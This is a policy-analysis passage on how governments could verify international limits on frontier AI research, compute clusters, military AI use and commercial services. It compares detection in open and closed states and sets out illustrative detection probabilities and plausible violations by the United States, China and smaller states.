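Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, so a cap on computing power may not halt progress for long. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check a ban on some of this research. He cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and MIRI's draft would allow clusters twice as large outside monitored sites.

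A secret programme would leave larger traces when it tested its ideas at scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some help only in larger models. A state could therefore hide its early research more easily than the large experiments needed to confirm that a method was useful.

Before that stage, detection would rely mainly on tracking researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, few enough that intelligence agencies could notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the United States might be building a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research private.

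Scher lists 28 measures that could help to verify the ban. Several would work much better in an open society:

- **Rewards and asylum.** Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. An American financial regulator has paid over $2 billion to informants since 2010. A government that controls travel by specialists and their families could keep them from using such an offer.
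- **Signed statements.** Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. An employee who can safely refuse to sign sends a useful warning. Where refusal is dangerous, the signatures show very little.
- **Criminal penalties, stings and searches.** These could deter companies and individual academics, but the police are unlikely to investigate a project that their own government ordered.

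International inspectors could fill some of this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever demanded one. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches. A closed state might agree to such searches and still delay the inspectors long enough to move a few computers.

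He also guesses that a legal ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Even if it is right, a state project could make up a large share of the remaining work, because the government would protect its workers.

Automation makes the forecast less certain. Scher notes that copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them would raise fewer legal and moral objections. He accepts that some of his measures are unready or may prove undesirable, and he leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. If a ban allowed safety research, a government could put that label on work that also made its models more capable.

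Regime type should matter most for limits on AI research, because small experiments leave few physical traces and the work needs skilled people. But a democracy's advantage in transparency depends on the research staying in ordinary companies and universities, and much of that advantage is lost once the government classifies the work.

### Military and commercial use

Limits on how AI weapons are used come closest to the worst case in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors who read the software to check would learn how to defeat the weapon.

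Outsiders cannot always tell whether a weapon chose its own target, even after it has been used in combat. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating soldiers the year before. The panel wrote that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve an attack.

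Soldiers, programmers and contractors could reveal cheating. American employees have publicly opposed military AI work before, which gives the United States some advantage in openness. That advantage shrinks when the details are classified, and in wartime even people who dislike a weapon may not want to help the enemy by describing it.

Commercial use is much easier to check if a company sells the forbidden service to the public, because foreigners can buy and test it, whatever the seller's government wants. They cannot test a forbidden system that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, for example to design its next model.

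The table gives illustrative chances of detection over two years. "Outside detection" means detection by inspectors, intelligence services and foreign customers. The calculation treats outside detection and disclosure by insiders as independent.

| Limit | Outside detection | Insiders, open state | Insiders, closed state | Total, open state | Total, closed state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
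| Cluster of thousands of chips | 80% | 30% | 10% | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Restricted research in a company | 10% | 30% | 10% | 37% | 19% | 18 points |
| Classified military use | 20% | 10% | 5% | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
| Public sale of a forbidden service | 90% | 30% | 10% | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

The gap is small for large clusters because outsiders would probably find them anyway, and small for classified military use because insiders in both kinds of state mostly keep quiet. The better numbers for a large cluster depend on the parties having accepted effective inspection, which no government has yet done for AI.

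### The motives of a leader and a follower

Trump says the United States leads China in AI by at least a year. Asked in September about sharing AI technology with China, he replied, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months. A lead of either size could affect which country gains more from cheating.

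A freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, so the follower would have an obvious reason to cheat, since it could catch up while its rival stood still. It might also resent being kept permanently behind, as the Japanese navy did under the Washington treaty. But the leader has more secrets to lose to inspectors and may insist on weak verification, which would make it easier for both sides to cheat.

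A leader close to a decisive capability is more tempted to cheat than this suggests, because it needs less time to finish in secret. Suppose the leader needs one more year of forbidden work, the follower needs two, and each year brings a 20% chance of detection. The leader then has a 20% chance of being caught, and the follower 36%. If G is 30 and C is 70 for both, the threshold for deterrence is 30%, so the leader cheats and the follower does not. If catching up is worth more to the follower, so that its G is 50, its threshold rises to about 42% and it cheats too.

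China would have a separate reason to comply if an agreement gave it better access to chips. In the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". If Washington eased those controls in return for a limit and could restore them after a breach, China would have more to lose from being caught cheating, much as sanctions relief once gave Iran a reason to keep the nuclear deal. But this incentive would weaken as China's own chips improved.

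### Plausible violations

A smaller state could cheat for itself or on behalf of a larger one. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is an autocracy building large data centres with American companies, and it signed Washington's declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026. The United States would have good access to those sites but might not want to embarrass a partner. A small democracy with a dangerous enemy, such as Israel, might care more about military uses than about the largest models.

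If an agreement restricted research but had weak inspection, China would probably have the best chance of cheating unnoticed. The United States would be more likely to run a classified programme and argue on legal grounds that the agreement allowed it. It is less clear which would want to cheat more, because that depends on who is ahead and how close each thinks it is to a decisive advantage.

The table is a judgement about what each state could plausibly authorise. It is not evidence that any of them plans to do so.

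| State | Plausible violation | Gain | Likeliest detector | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Classified training above a computing cap, described as defensive research | Keeps or extends its lead | Insiders, congressional investigators or Chinese intelligence | Whether a president would prefer to withdraw openly |
| United States | Military AI that acts with only nominal human approval | Faster decisions in war | Military staff, contractors or evidence from combat | What "human involvement" requires |
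| China | Restricted research in a state laboratory or a company under state direction | Catches up without a large new cluster | Foreign intelligence or a defector | How many people must know, and whether any can leave |
| China | Hidden cluster of domestic, smuggled or remotely rented chips | Trains models that the agreement forbids | Satellites, chip records or foreign data-centre operators | How many chips are missing from the count |
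| Smaller state with large data centres | Secret training for itself or a larger partner | Money, technology or protection | The chip supplier or the partner's intelligence service | Whether a friendly government would expose it |
| Smaller state with a dangerous enemy | Forbidden autonomy in weapons | Offsets a larger army | The enemy, or investigators after a war | Whether anyone can prove how the weapon chose its target |
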